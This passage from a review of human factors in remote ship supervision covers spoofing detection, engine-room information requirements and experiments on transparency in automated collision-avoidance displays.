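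A spoof that makes the position jump 500 metres in a second is easy to catch, because the ship would have had to travel at nearly 1,000 knots. A slow spoof is harder to catch, because a false drift of 0.2 metres a second looks like a current of 0.4 knots but adds up to 720 metres in an hour. An autopilot that corrects for this imaginary current will steer the ship off its route while the chart shows it on track. Only an independent source can reveal the error, as with the drifting gyrocompass in Chan's experiments.

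Radar can measure the distance to a headland, a depth sounder can show whether the depth matches the chart, and inertial sensors can estimate how far the ship has moved without any outside signal. The inertial estimate drifts, so it catches sudden changes better than slow ones. Two satellite receivers are a poor check on each other because the same false signal can deceive both. Kondratyev and colleagues make a similar point about duplicate sensors that share a clock or a power supply.

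A supervisor who knows that a reading is false may still not know whether a cyberattack or an ordinary fault caused it. The specialists interviewed said the industry currently has difficulty telling the two apart, and they wanted training in how to do so. A worn sensor usually affects one reading, so when several unrelated systems go wrong together, the cause is more likely to be an attack, a power failure or a network fault. Records of recent logins and software changes may help to distinguish between these, but a navigator would probably need a cyber specialist to interpret them. Some interviewees wanted such a specialist to work alongside the navigation team, as well as alerts for cyber incidents, data integrity checks and prepared checklists.

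The supervisor should first stop relying on the suspect data, switch to an independent source and give the ship more room, without waiting to learn whether the cause is a sensor fault or an attack. The cause matters for the next step, because a backup on the same network is probably safe to use after a sensor fault, but an attack may also have compromised the backup, the alarms and even the link that carries the supervisor's commands. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to check. After an attack, a telephone call to the local vessel traffic service, which can look for the ship on its own radar, may therefore be more useful than another screen in the control room.

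## What information supervisors need

A supervisor can find out where the ship is by calling the vessel traffic service. Most of the supervisor's other questions concern the ship itself, and its systems produce far more data than anyone can watch. Designers have to choose which data to send ashore and which to display, usually long before they know which problems the ship will have.

An information requirement is a piece of information a person must have to make a particular decision. It may be a simple reading, such as oil pressure, or something that no sensor measures, such as how soon a small steam leak will become a large one.

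### From a goal to a list of readings

Researchers usually identify these requirements through goal-directed task analysis, which grew out of Endsley's work on air traffic controllers and airline pilots in the 1990s. The analyst starts from a goal and asks experienced people which decisions it involves and what they need to know for each one. The analyst then sorts the answers into the three levels of situation awareness.

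Han, Abeysiriwardhane and colleagues (2025), in *Situation awareness information requirement for marine engine room monitoring*, used this method with marine engineers. One of the decisions they analysed was whether a ship will need to run two generators in parallel. In simplified form, the engineers' answer was:

- Perception: the load on the generator now, and the load it can carry.
- Comprehension: how much capacity is spare, how large a surge each big machine draws when it starts, and whether the manoeuvre calls for a generator in reserve, as a narrow passage does.
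- Projection: which big machines, such as the bow thruster, the ship is about to use.

In the channel example, the power management system stopped a generator based only on the present load. An engineer who also knew about the narrow passage and the thruster would probably have kept the generator running.

Starting from decisions helps analysts avoid copying today's displays, which often show a value only because a sensor for it exists. Analysts usually consult small groups of experts. Sharma interviewed seven navigators to analyze conventional navigation, and Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin (2021) worked with eight pilots on docking.

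The method's main weakness is that experts can describe only their current work and the problems they foresee. Hardly anyone has spent years supervising several uncrewed ships, so few experts can say from experience what that job requires. The engineers could list the surge from starting a thruster, which is an old problem, but not a conflict between two programs that nobody had yet installed together.

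The information needs an analyst identifies also depend on the questions they ask. Han and colleagues found that most projection-level items came up only when they asked about a specific decision. For example, how fast a steam leak will get worse does not matter until there is a leak, so an analyst who never asks about leaks will not learn that supervisors need this information.

In *Mission-oriented situation awareness information requirements of submariners*, Wang, Yu and colleagues criticise many studies that list information needs for not defining their items precisely. "Fuel quality", for instance, could mean several measurements or an engineer's opinion. In *A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions*, van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath add that a person has to be aware of only some of the listed information, and that which items matter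 depends on the system and the individual as well as the task, so even a complete list is not enough to design a screen.

### Supervising automated collision avoidance

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, applied the method to software that steers a ship clear of others. The resulting thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, draws on interviews with 11 navigators and observations of their work. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023) describes how the analysis combined what navigators did and said on the bridge with the collision regulations, written procedures and case studies. The analysis covered first how people avoid collisions now, then how they would supervise software doing it. Specialists checked the results in workshops.

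A navigator who decides to turn already knows the reason for the turn. A supervisor has to find it out, so the requirements include the software's own reasoning as well as the traffic. In van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues' *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, they fall into three layers:

- Decisions: what the ship is doing, what it will do next, and whether it intends to give way. In one illustration, the radar screen shows a planned 12-degree turn to starboard and the ship's track for the next 18 minutes.
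- Analysis: which ships the software considers dangerous or relevant, what kind of encounter it thinks it is in, where it has room to manoeuvre, and how it arrived at a safe speed.
- Input data: every object the software has detected, how it has classified each one, and the state of its sensors.

The researchers propose the first layer as the minimum, because a supervisor will probably want to know first whether the software can avoid the collision. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats the reasoning as layers to add to the decisions. This order seems right for checking software that works properly, but it is riskier when a sensor is wrong. With Chan's drifting gyrocompass, the plan and the analysis could both have looked sensible, and any clue would have been in the layer that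 the supervisor opens last.

van de Merwe and colleagues point out that the task analysis shows what information to make available, but not how much of it to show or when. Showing everything would probably overload the supervisor, while a single item might not explain the software's behaviour. Preferences offer some guidance: in a test by Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, participants preferred layers that helped them to project what would happen next.

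To prepare for an experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues also created 70 traffic situations. Land or other ships could limit the supervised ship's room to turn, but the researchers left out bad weather, technical failures and any other problem with the ship itself. That is reasonable in a controlled experiment, but at sea such problems could leave the ship unable to carry out a good plan.

### An engine room seen from shore

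Han and colleagues' study is the engineering counterpart. The researchers built the basic structure from about 50 hours of interviews with two second engineers, then interviewed another 29 chief and second engineers for a total of 28 hours. The final lists cover nine types of machinery, such as generators and boilers, and twelve systems that connect them, such as fuel and cooling water. Nearly two-thirds of the interview time came from the first two engineers, so the lists may reflect their ships and habits more than would be expected with 31 interviewees.

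For each machine or system, the engineers answered the same three questions:

1. What shows that it is doing its main job?
2. What shows its overall condition?
3. If something has changed, what could have caused it?

The third question makes the lists long because the cause is often outside the machine that shows the problem. A boiler that burns more fuel than usual may have a worn part, but cold weather may also be drawing more heat out of the ship, or a purifier may be cleaning the fuel badly. To decide what to do about a steam leak from the boiler, a supervisor needs 18 items of information, including the level in the bilge tank and how fast the ship is using fresh water.

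Engineers also compare readings to confirm that a job is really happening. When they pump out bilge water, for instance, they check the discharge rate against the fall in the tank's water level. A supervisor on shore could not do this if the display showed only the discharge rate.

Much of the information on the lists never reaches an ordinary monitoring system. Engineers judge the colour of the exhaust and the lubricating oil by eye. They find small steam leaks on their rounds, well before enough water collects at the bottom of the engine room to set off an alarm. They also keep records, which show trends that no single reading would. If an air compressor runs longer each day, for example, it may be wearing out, the pipes may be leaking, or the crew may simply be using more air. If nobody is aboard to keep these records, software has to do it.

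Han and colleagues conclude that an owner who moves people ashore must also transfer the information those people generate. Copying the existing displays is not enough, because their designers assumed that someone would be in the engine room. But every replacement sensor gives the supervisor more to watch. Heat and vibration are particularly hard to reproduce in a control room, so designers tend to turn them into pictures, which adds to the supervisor's visual load.

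Han and colleagues mainly criticize the industry for treating situation awareness as knowing what is visible from the bridge. They point to work on automatic object detection and three-dimensional views around the ship by the Korean KASS project and *Designing the Future of Full Autonomous Ship*, a project involving the Japanese shipping company NYK, but they found no comparable support for monitoring an engine room. Nuclear power plants show why this matters. Their operators, like people monitoring an engine room, don't steer anything, yet 18 of the 41 nuclear incidents in one analysis the paper cites involved a lack of awareness of the state of the plant or one of its systems.

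The criticism is fair for those two projects but not for the whole industry. MUNIN's operators dealt with engine faults, and Massterly is moving the chief engineer's job ashore. Still, a control room that shows the sea in detail could easily give operators too little information about the cooling system.

### Key readings or all of them

Showing only the most important items can keep a long list manageable. *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) reports an experiment in which 16 marine engineers used two displays based on Han and colleagues' requirements. Both grouped readings by what they help an engineer to judge, such as combustion or cylinder cooling. One display showed every reading, while the other showed only those rated as important in earlier research, with the rest a click away.

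Each engineer monitored a simulated engine in four scenarios of nine and a half minutes, each with two two-minute faults. In the two easier scenarios, the engineers detected faults about equally well with either display. In the two harder ones, they detected a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked turbocharger filter significantly more often with the full display (p = 0.046 and p = 0.020), and noticed them sooner.

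Most participants clicked constantly, although the researchers had expected them to open the hidden readings only occasionally. Participants' attention stayed near the cursor. Every participant looked at the relevant readings at least once during each fault, but some did not realise that the values had changed.

This is stronger evidence against hiding information behind clicks than against showing less of it. The experiment involved only one engine, and nine of the 16 engineers said the amount of information was about right. A supervisor with six ships might answer differently. The harder scenarios also contained different faults from the easier ones, so the type of fault may explain the result as well as the workload does.

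### Seven stories from the Swedish ferries

A Swedish project approached the same problem in reverse, starting with a large amount of data and no clear idea of its purpose. *The Remote Support Centre* (Klang, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2025) describes work between 2021 and 2024 to connect three ferries to a centre in Stockholm. The centre would support the crews aboard, who would stay in charge. The ferries could transmit thousands of technical signals, and the team had to decide which would be useful ashore.

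They began with stories. In telephone interviews of about 20 minutes, four skippers described stressful situations in which they would have liked help. The team combined these with ideas from project meetings and wrote seven scenarios of about a page each. Then they asked what would have alerted someone ashore:

| Scenario | Information that would help the centre |
|---|---|
| A routine scan of the ship's systems turns up an electrical fault | A sudden change in the temperature of the air entering the engine, followed by a check of the cooling water |
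| Fog and heavy rain make navigation difficult | Unusual rudder angles |
| A ferry moves to a different route at short notice | The planned route and its distance from shallow water |
| High engine temperatures force a ferry to stop while a cruise ship passes | Engine temperatures and nearby traffic |
| A ferry has to anchor near rocks in a storm | The anchor and the depth of water |
| Batteries fail to charge overnight | A low-charge alarm |
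| A large group of drunk passengers causes trouble on midsummer eve | A discreet alarm button for the crew |

The team explored four of the scenarios, including the fog and the storm, in ship simulators. Each workshop included someone who knew the situation, a skipper familiar with the simulator, a technical expert and a researcher. They could stop at the difficult moment and discuss which instruments mattered.

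A story can give further meaning to a listed signal, such as the rudder angle. An engineer would normally use the rudder angle to check that the steering gear works. In the fog scenario, unusual rudder movements suggest that the ferry may be off course or that its skipper is struggling. On an uncrewed ship, they might show that the autopilot is working against a strong current.

By April 2024, the centre's workstation displayed data on battery chargers, pumps, rudders, generators and propeller alarms. The team had also discussed engine temperatures and vibration. The system was to notify the operator when a value crossed a set limit or behaved irregularly. A rule for irregular behaviour could catch a gradual drift earlier than MUNIN's fixed thresholds. Klang and colleagues do not report how many false alarms such a rule would produce.

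Sorting the signals remained a huge task. Many still had their original labels, such as "Im_Bat_charger_24V_alarm_PS", which would not help a tired operator much. In live tests that summer, staff ashore checked generators, alarms and battery charging and exchanged daily reports with the crews. Klang and colleagues, some of whom work for ABB, which sells equipment for sending ship data ashore, found this useful, but they did not measure whether anyone noticed problems sooner. Several of the ideas for helping with navigation had not yet been tried on real voyages.

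Stories have some of the same limits as expert interviews, because skippers tell the ones they remember. But a story can keep together events that a list would separate. A requirements document would probably put the engine temperature and the cruise ship in different chapters, although they were one problem for the skipper.

### The Prometheus workstation

Operators may also discover what they need only when they try to work without it. A team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed Prometheus, a workstation for controlling vessels from shore. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, it went through seven design cycles, each drawing on operators' comments, usability tests and biometric measurements. The early prototypes included a single screen in a van. The most elaborate was a cockpit with a 225-degree panoramic display, sound that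 seems to come from the right direction, and controls with touch feedback.

This method can reveal needs that people would not mention in an interview. For example, a navigator may not think to list the direction of a sound as a requirement, but may notice immediately when it is missing.

The team tested the workstation on the small autonomous ferry *milliAmpere1*. The cluster's article reports that the panoramic view, directional sound, touch feedback and simpler controls substantially improved situation awareness and reduced mental effort. It gives no figures and presents the features together, so it is hard to tell whether the expensive panorama mattered more than the sound. That comparison would help anyone equipping a centre for ten ships.

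Han and colleagues' criticism partly applies to Prometheus, since much of its equipment recreates the experience of being on a bridge. That is a sensible priority for steering a ferry. Han and colleagues themselves cite a focus group study in which sight contributed to most of the information navigators perceive, ahead of balance, heat, sound and smell. But the panorama would be much less useful to a supervisor trying to find out why an engine is overheating.

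### A cooling fault while another ship crosses

The Swedish scenario of a hot engine and a passing cruise ship involves both the navigator's and the engineer's information needs. A hypothetical version with numbers shows how these needs interact.

A cargo ship with nobody aboard is making 12 knots along a coast, and another ship is crossing from its port side. Under the collision regulations, the other ship has to give way, and the cargo ship should keep its course and speed. The other ship's officer has turned to pass half a nautical mile astern of the cargo ship in eight minutes.

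Meanwhile, plastic is collecting on the filter of the cargo ship's seawater inlet. The seawater cools a freshwater circuit, which in turn cools the engine and the generators. As the flow of seawater falls, a control valve sends more of the fresh water through the cooler, and the temperature stays normal. Once the valve is fully open, it can do no more. The engine's cooling water has now reached 92 °C and is rising by 1 °C a minute. At 95 °C, a safety system will reduce the engine's power and slow the ship to 6 knots. The time remaining is

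t = (95 − 92) / 1 = 3 minutes

The other officer expects the ship to keep moving at 12 knots and cover 1.6 nautical miles in eight minutes. If it slows to 6 knots after three minutes, it will cover only 1.1 nautical miles, leaving it half a nautical mile behind its expected position and directly in the other ship's path. A real ship loses speed gradually and would get a little further, but the margin would still be dangerously small. Protecting the machinery would therefore endanger the ship, as it did on the *Viking Sky*.

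A supervisor who foresees this has better options. Slowing to 10 knots at once would put the ship about 0.27 nautical miles behind its expected position, so the other ship would still pass 0.23 nautical miles astern. Because the power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, the ship would then need slightly less than 60% of its current power, which might stop the temperature from rising. The supervisor could also switch to a second seawater inlet, and should radio the other officer about the change of speed.

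To get that far in three minutes, the supervisor needs several kinds of information:

| Step | What the supervisor needs | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Trends, and how hard the automation is working to keep a value normal | The cooling water is warming by 1 °C a minute, and the control valve is already fully open |
| Diagnose | Links between systems | The generators are warming too, and they depend on the same seawater |
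| Diagnose | Readings that separate one cause from another | The sea is no warmer than before, but the pressure drop across the inlet filter has doubled |
| Decide | Time remaining | Three minutes until the automatic slow-down, and eight until the other ship crosses |
| Decide | The automation's limits | The collision avoidance software assumes that the ship can keep its speed |
| Decide | Available options and what each would cost | Slow to 10 knots now, change inlets, or delay the slow-down and risk damaging the engine |
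| Act | Controls that work from shore, and confirmation of their effect | The second inlet has opened, the temperature has stopped rising, and the other officer has acknowledged the call |

The valve position would give the earliest warning because it shows how much longer the automation can keep the temperature under control. While the valve can still open further, the temperature shows only that the automation is working. Han and colleagues' list for the cooling system includes the valve position, the sea temperature, the pressure on each side of the inlet filter, and the temperatures on past voyages in similar conditions. With these, a supervisor could tell a blocked filter from warm seawater fairly quickly.

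The automation's limits are harder to display. Van de Merwe lists as an open problem whether supervisors should detect for themselves that a system is outside its design limits or the system should alert them. Neither approach would help in a case like the channel, where every system is still working within its limits.

Neither set of requirements fully covers this problem. In Han and colleagues' analysis, the decision to adjust the engine's speed depends on the engine's load and operating state, the rudder angle, and how close the engine is to an automatic slow-down or shutdown. These factors do not include other ships. Van de Merwe and colleagues' traffic situations leave out technical failures. The most important fact here involves both the engine and traffic, because the ship will slow down in three minutes while another officer is relying on its speed.

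An analyst could find this requirement by interviewing a navigator and an engineer together about what each needs from the other. The navigator might ask, "Can we hold this speed for the next ten minutes?" The answer would be a good addition to any collision avoidance display. But Han and colleagues' 21 machines and systems alone form 210 possible pairs and 1,330 groups of three, so interviews won't cover every combination.

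### When the list runs out

On a quiet watch, the supervisor mainly needs to know whether the ship is behaving as expected and how close it is to a limit. For the cooling system, one line could be enough, such as "Temperature normal, valve 60% open." Anything more would distract the supervisor from the other systems, and perhaps from other ships.

An unforeseen problem calls for more information, and nobody can say in advance exactly which items. Han and colleagues found that engineers consider more information as soon as something changes, because they have to work out whether the cause lies inside the machine or elsewhere. The supervisor then needs a way to search:

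- the recent history of any reading, to see what changed first
- a map of which systems supply or control others
- a record of what the automation has done lately, such as stopping a generator
- the raw readings behind any summary or alarm
- independent sources for checking the readings that matter most.

Unlike Porathe's display, this one could help even when the software cannot identify the fault, because a map of the cooling circuit is the same whatever has blocked it. However, searching takes time and attention, as it did for the engineers who kept clicking for hidden readings. Keeping related readings on one screen would help the supervisor follow the water from the inlet to the engine without opening a new window at every step.

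The display ashore has to show what a person in the engine room knows or can check directly: how old the data are, which ship they come from, whether the sensors are working properly and whether each command has worked. Remote operators can also become disoriented. Han and colleagues cite a study of search-and-rescue robots in which operators spent an average of 30% of their time working out the robot's situation.

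People aboard also pick up context without trying. An engineer may remember that a colleague cleaned the filter this morning, or that the ship has just passed through floating rubbish. A supervisor who takes over from shore at noon will not know these things unless someone has recorded them. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, identify the loss of physical cues in both navigation and engineering as a key challenge. They also warn that fragmented interfaces, floods of alarms and unreliable connections make this worse, particularly when time is short.

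A shore centre can have better information than a small crew in some respects. It can more easily compare one ship's cooling temperatures with those of its sister ships, or with those from last summer's voyages. The Swedish centre was meant to send this kind of processed information back to the ferries.

In the case of the blocked inlet, an engineer aboard could confirm the diagnosis by opening the filter and finding the plastic. A supervisor ashore needs a pressure sensor on each side of the filter to confirm it. If the designers fitted only one sensor, the supervisor may have to switch inlets without knowing the cause and watch whether the temperature falls.

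## Whether showing the automation's reasoning improves performance

A supervisor ashore may need another sensor to find out why the seawater pressure has fallen, but the software's reasons for turning the ship are already in the computer, and designers only have to put them on the screen. Researchers use the term "transparency" for showing what the automation perceives, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it will do. In experiments, transparency usually helps people understand automation that is working properly, but there is much less evidence that it helps them notice when the automation is wrong.

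### One head-on encounter, layer by layer

The three layers of information for supervising collision avoidance follow a model of how people process information, but in reverse, from the decision back to the input data. van de Merwe and colleagues illustrate them on a radar screen, with the supervised ship in the centre and another ship approaching head-on:

| Layer | What the screen shows | What the supervisor can learn |
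|---|---|---|
| Decision and planned action | "GW" for give way, a 12-degree turn to starboard, the speed, and the planned track in three steps of six minutes | What the ship is about to do |
| Analysis | The approaching ship in red, because it would pass too close; a second ship in orange, because it matters during the turn; the room to manoeuvre in the next six minutes; the factors behind the safe speed | Why the ship is turning, and what limits the turn |
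| Input data | A green circle around every object the software has detected, with its type, and the state of the sensors | What the software has noticed |

A supervisor who sees only the planned turn may wonder whether the software has noticed the other ship. The second layer shows that it has by colouring the ship orange. The third layer is most useful when a marking is missing. A faint radar echo without a green circle may be a small boat that the software has overlooked, even though the other two layers look normal.

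Before the main experiment, two navigators reviewed five such situations in a workshop. They described aloud how they thought the software would resolve each conflict, rather than how they would have resolved it themselves.

### Thirty-four navigators

In the main maritime test, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, 2024). The test used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, which the researchers had defined in advance by the room to manoeuvre. They also used four levels of transparency, varying how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

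The researchers measured situation awareness, mental workload and the time navigators took to understand the display:

- More transparency improved situation awareness.
- It did not increase mental workload.
- Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning.
- Complex traffic worsened situation awareness, workload and comprehension time, whatever the level of transparency.
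- There was one exception. At the second level of situation awareness, comprehension, transparency cancelled out the effect of complex traffic.

The exception is encouraging because supervisors most need help in complex traffic. But comprehension here meant understanding the system's reasoning, and a display that spells out that reasoning supplies much of the answer. Because the navigators' task was to interpret the displays, the experiment supports a claim about understanding but provides little evidence about whether a supervisor would spot a bad plan and take control in time.

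The slower comprehension could matter a great deal at sea. In the earlier example of an alert three minutes before a collision, the supervisor was already 30 seconds late, mostly because of the time it took to understand the situation. Extra reading would lengthen that delay unless the alert came earlier. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in time-critical uses.

Madsen and colleagues got more mixed results in a separate simulator test with students and licensed navigators. They measured situation awareness by questioning participants about the situation, and found that transparency layers did not improve it at every level. They also observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which is worrying in someone whose job is to intervene.

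### Seventeen studies from other fields

Before running their experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed the evidence from safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 experiments. Nine were military and none came from merchant shipping. The results depended on what participants had to do:

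- In six studies, people responded to the automation's proposals. Transparency generally helped them accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, without adding workload. It made responses slower in one study, faster in two and no different in another.
- In five, people supervised automation and stepped in when necessary. Situation awareness and performance tended to improve, and workload rose in only one study.
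- In six, people only monitored. These showed no clear pattern, and most did not measure performance at all because participants had nothing to do.

The second group of studies is closest to a ship supervisor's work. It includes three nuclear control-room experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. These are especially useful because the participants were licensed operators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing beside each piece of equipment, or the automation announced its actions aloud. Operators responded faster, detected more deviations and reported less workload. Their situation awareness improved when messages explained why equipment had failed, but not when they reported only what had failed.

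In the third experiment, software ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current and past actions. The benefits disappeared, and operators even detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not keep up with both the plant and the software, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

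Supervising a highly autonomous ship resembles the third experiment more than the first two. A supervisor who studies a panel about the software's reasoning has less time to look at the sea. Showing the reasoning on the radar picture, as in the head-on encounter, avoids part of this problem, but the supervisor must still divide attention between the navigation panel and the engine displays.

The review's overall trend is favourable, but the size of the benefit is hard to estimate. Twelve of the 17 studies used non-experts, such as university students, and samples ranged from 10 to 176. The choice of measure also mattered. In one study, transparency improved participants' situation awareness when it was tested with questions but made no difference to their self-ratings, which may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

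### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A newer paper, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), shows how transparency can improve accuracy without making people better at catching errors. In its experiment, 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions. For each, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

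The basic display showed how much weight the program gave each criterion. The fuller display added the program's score for each vehicle and the conditions it had taken into account, such as rain. When the program was wrong, the fuller display contained evidence of the error. Either a symbol was missing because the program had ignored a condition, or the number beside a symbol was wrong.

With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often (p < 0.001), decided faster (p < 0.001) and reported less workload (p = 0.002), but they did not reject incorrect advice more often. Several earlier experiments with similar tasks also found no improvement in rejecting incorrect advice, and one, by Bhaskara and colleagues, found that people became worse at rejecting it.

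The researchers used two standard measures from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general tendency to agree:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice a person accepts, F is the share of incorrect advice they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. In an invented example, H rises from 85% to 92% while F stays at 30%, so d′ improves from 1.56 to 1.93 and c moves from −0.26 to −0.44. The person discriminates better and agrees more readily, but still accepts 30% of incorrect advice. Both measures moved in these directions in the experiment.

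If a ship's software makes 1,000 proposals and ten are bad, the same invented figures imply that the fuller display would prevent about 70 needless rejections. This is useful because every needless takeover takes time and introduces its own risks. But the supervisor would still accept three bad proposals with either display, and those might cause a collision.

The experiment also tested a simpler aid, in which the program labeled its advice as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. When the label showed lower confidence, students rejected more bad advice but also more good advice.

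The studies can be set side by side:

| | Understanding or accuracy | Workload | Speed | Rejecting bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van de Merwe and colleagues, 34 navigators | Better situation awareness | No increase | Slower when reasoning was shown | Outside the interpretation task |
| van de Merwe and colleagues, 17 studies | Usually better or unchanged | Usually unchanged or lower | Mixed | Better in some studies |
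| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students | Better overall accuracy | Lower | Faster | No change |

The two studies agree that a well-designed display need not overload people. They disagree about speed, probably because the tasks differed. The students had to do sums, many of which the fuller display did for them. The navigators could already see what the ship would do, so the reasoning gave them more to read. A collision display could save time in the same way if it calculated something the supervisor would otherwise have to work out, such as how far apart two ships will pass after a turn.

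### When the suggested route comes without reasons

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) shows what people miss when they see only the automation's decision. In this small study at a Norwegian ship simulator, seven final-year deck officer students imagined that they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operation centre. When one ship raised a red flag, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. An electronic chart showed a suggested route, which the autopilot would follow unless the student intervened.

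An experienced navigator had drawn the routes in advance, but the students believed a working system had produced them. In four of the eight encounters, the route was deliberately worse than an available alternative, though it would not have caused a collision. Two students still said that none of the suggestions had been misleading.

The students understood simple encounters from the traffic and the collision regulations, but five of the seven said the suggestions were much harder to follow when more than one other ship was involved. In one encounter, two ships approached from starboard. The students thought the suggested route would turn to port and pass ahead of both, but it would pass behind the first ship and then turn to port to leave more room for the second. Someone might have had good reasons to reject that route, since it was one of the poor ones, but these students would have rejected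 it because they misunderstood where it went.

All seven students wanted a function that would simulate the rest of the encounter and show the outcome. Four wanted to know which collision regulations the system was applying, and three wanted to see which ships it had taken into account. On average, the students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 out of 100 and their understanding of how it built its picture of the situation at 40.

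These requests closely match the layers in the head-on encounter, which gives some support to van de Merwe's task analysis. The requests do not show that the layers would have improved decisions. Madsen and colleagues report ratings and interviews but not how often students followed the poor routes, and nobody in the study had a fuller display for comparison.

### Why this turn and not another?

Explaining a decision by comparing it with an alternative is a more selective approach, and arguably a more natural one. People who ask why a ship is turning to starboard often want to know why it isn't slowing down or turning to port. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that answers such questions from the software's own calculations. The software gives each possible route a total cost:

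φ = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

Each f is the cost of one concern, such as the risk of collision, a breach of the collision regulations or a departure from the planned course. The software chooses the route with the lowest total. To explain the choice, it finds the concern on which the chosen route beats the alternative by the most. With invented costs, the comparison might look like this:

| Concern | Turn to starboard | Keep the present course |
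|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 5 | 80 |
| Breach of the regulations | 0 | 10 |
| Departure from the planned course | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 90 |

The largest reduction is 75, for collision risk. The explanation would therefore state how close the two ships would pass on each route, which means more to a navigator than a score of 80.

This keeps the message short but leaves out whatever favours the alternative, here the 20 points for leaving the planned course. A route with a lower total must be better on at least one concern, so the software can always give a reason for its choice. If the software has missed a small boat, the boat adds nothing to either total, so the explanation will read just as well as a correct one.

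Four experienced officers tried the display on recordings of four encounters in calm conditions. They could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the proposed manoeuvre. They found the comparisons useful for understanding the system, particularly with several ships, but their ratings suggested that reading the explanations added workload. One officer ignored the explanations in the first encounter because the planned track was clear enough.

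The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four rejections concerned an encounter with two approaching ships, in which the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the regulations. A better explanation of the software's choice would not have met that need. Jose and colleagues note that the novelty of the display may have made the ratings more favourable. The study also had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations affect performance, although it can guide designers.

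Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that descriptive explanations had a more positive impact on participants than prescriptive ones. This would favour telling a supervisor "the ship ahead will pass at 200 metres" rather than "turn to starboard", although the finding is only weak evidence about what would help on a ship's bridge.

### Problems outside the software's reasoning

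All of these maritime displays explain the kinds of encounters their designers anticipated. The scenarios in the 34-navigator experiment allowed a direct conflict with only one ship at a time. The software in Jose's study had the exact positions of the other vessels.

Showing the automation's reasoning does not reveal dangers that the software has not considered. The ferry in Trondheim, for example, stopped for one boat and was then in the path of a second. A transparent display would have accurately shown the software's reasoning, with the first boat in red and a plan to stop, but it would not have shown the danger from the second boat.

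However, the second boat would have had no highlight, and a supervisor who noticed this could have concluded that the software was not dealing with it. Without the display, the supervisor might have assumed that the software was dealing with the boat. Transparency can therefore help with unforeseen problems by showing what the software has left out of its reasoning.

People have to notice the gap, though, and the uncrewed-vehicle experiment suggests they may not. Some of the program's errors appeared as a missing symbol, but the fuller display did not help students reject more bad advice. The students had been told that the program was only reasonably reliable, got feedback after every mission and had no other tasks. A supervisor of three ships whose software has been right for months would probably check less carefully.

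Marking the gap on the display might help, for example with a label on every nearby vessel that the current plan ignores, but this would create many unnecessary labels in a busy harbour. Alternatively, the display could show the assumptions behind a plan, such as the speed the ship must be able to keep, and let other systems check them. In the example of the blocked seawater inlet, the engine software could then have flagged that the ship was about to slow down. Neither idea was part of these experiments.

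### Explanations on request

The usual remedy for overload is to show the automation's reasoning only when people ask for it. Jose and colleagues recommend exploring this, and it suits officers who don't need help with a simple crossing. People might also read an explanation more carefully if they have asked for it.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, that tested the idea using a similar vehicle-selection task. The program was right 80% of the time. Students used the basic display, the fuller display, and a setup that let them choose between the two.

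The students chose the fuller display on only 41% of missions, although it cost them no time. Twelve students in the first experiment and 21 in the second never chose it. Being able to choose did not improve accuracy compared with either fixed display. Deciding whether to look also added a small task, and in the first experiment workload was higher in the blocks with a choice (p = 0.02).

This is weaker evidence against explanations on request than it first appears, because the fuller display did not improve overall accuracy in these experiments even when it was always on, so there was no accuracy benefit that offering a choice could preserve or increase. When Tatasciore and colleagues pool their group's studies of this task, they still find that always showing the fuller display improves accuracy, speeds up decisions and lowers workload. In an earlier experiment they describe, people who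 requested information as needed decided faster than people who had to step through all of it, with similar accuracy.

The more serious difficulty is how people chose when to see the fuller display. In the first experiment, students asked for it on missions they had rated as harder (an average of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others). Raising the penalty for a mistake made no significant difference. A supervisor who follows the same pattern will open the reasoning when the traffic looks complicated and leave it closed when everything looks calm, as it did in Chan's case of the drifting gyrocompass.

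### Displays that adapt

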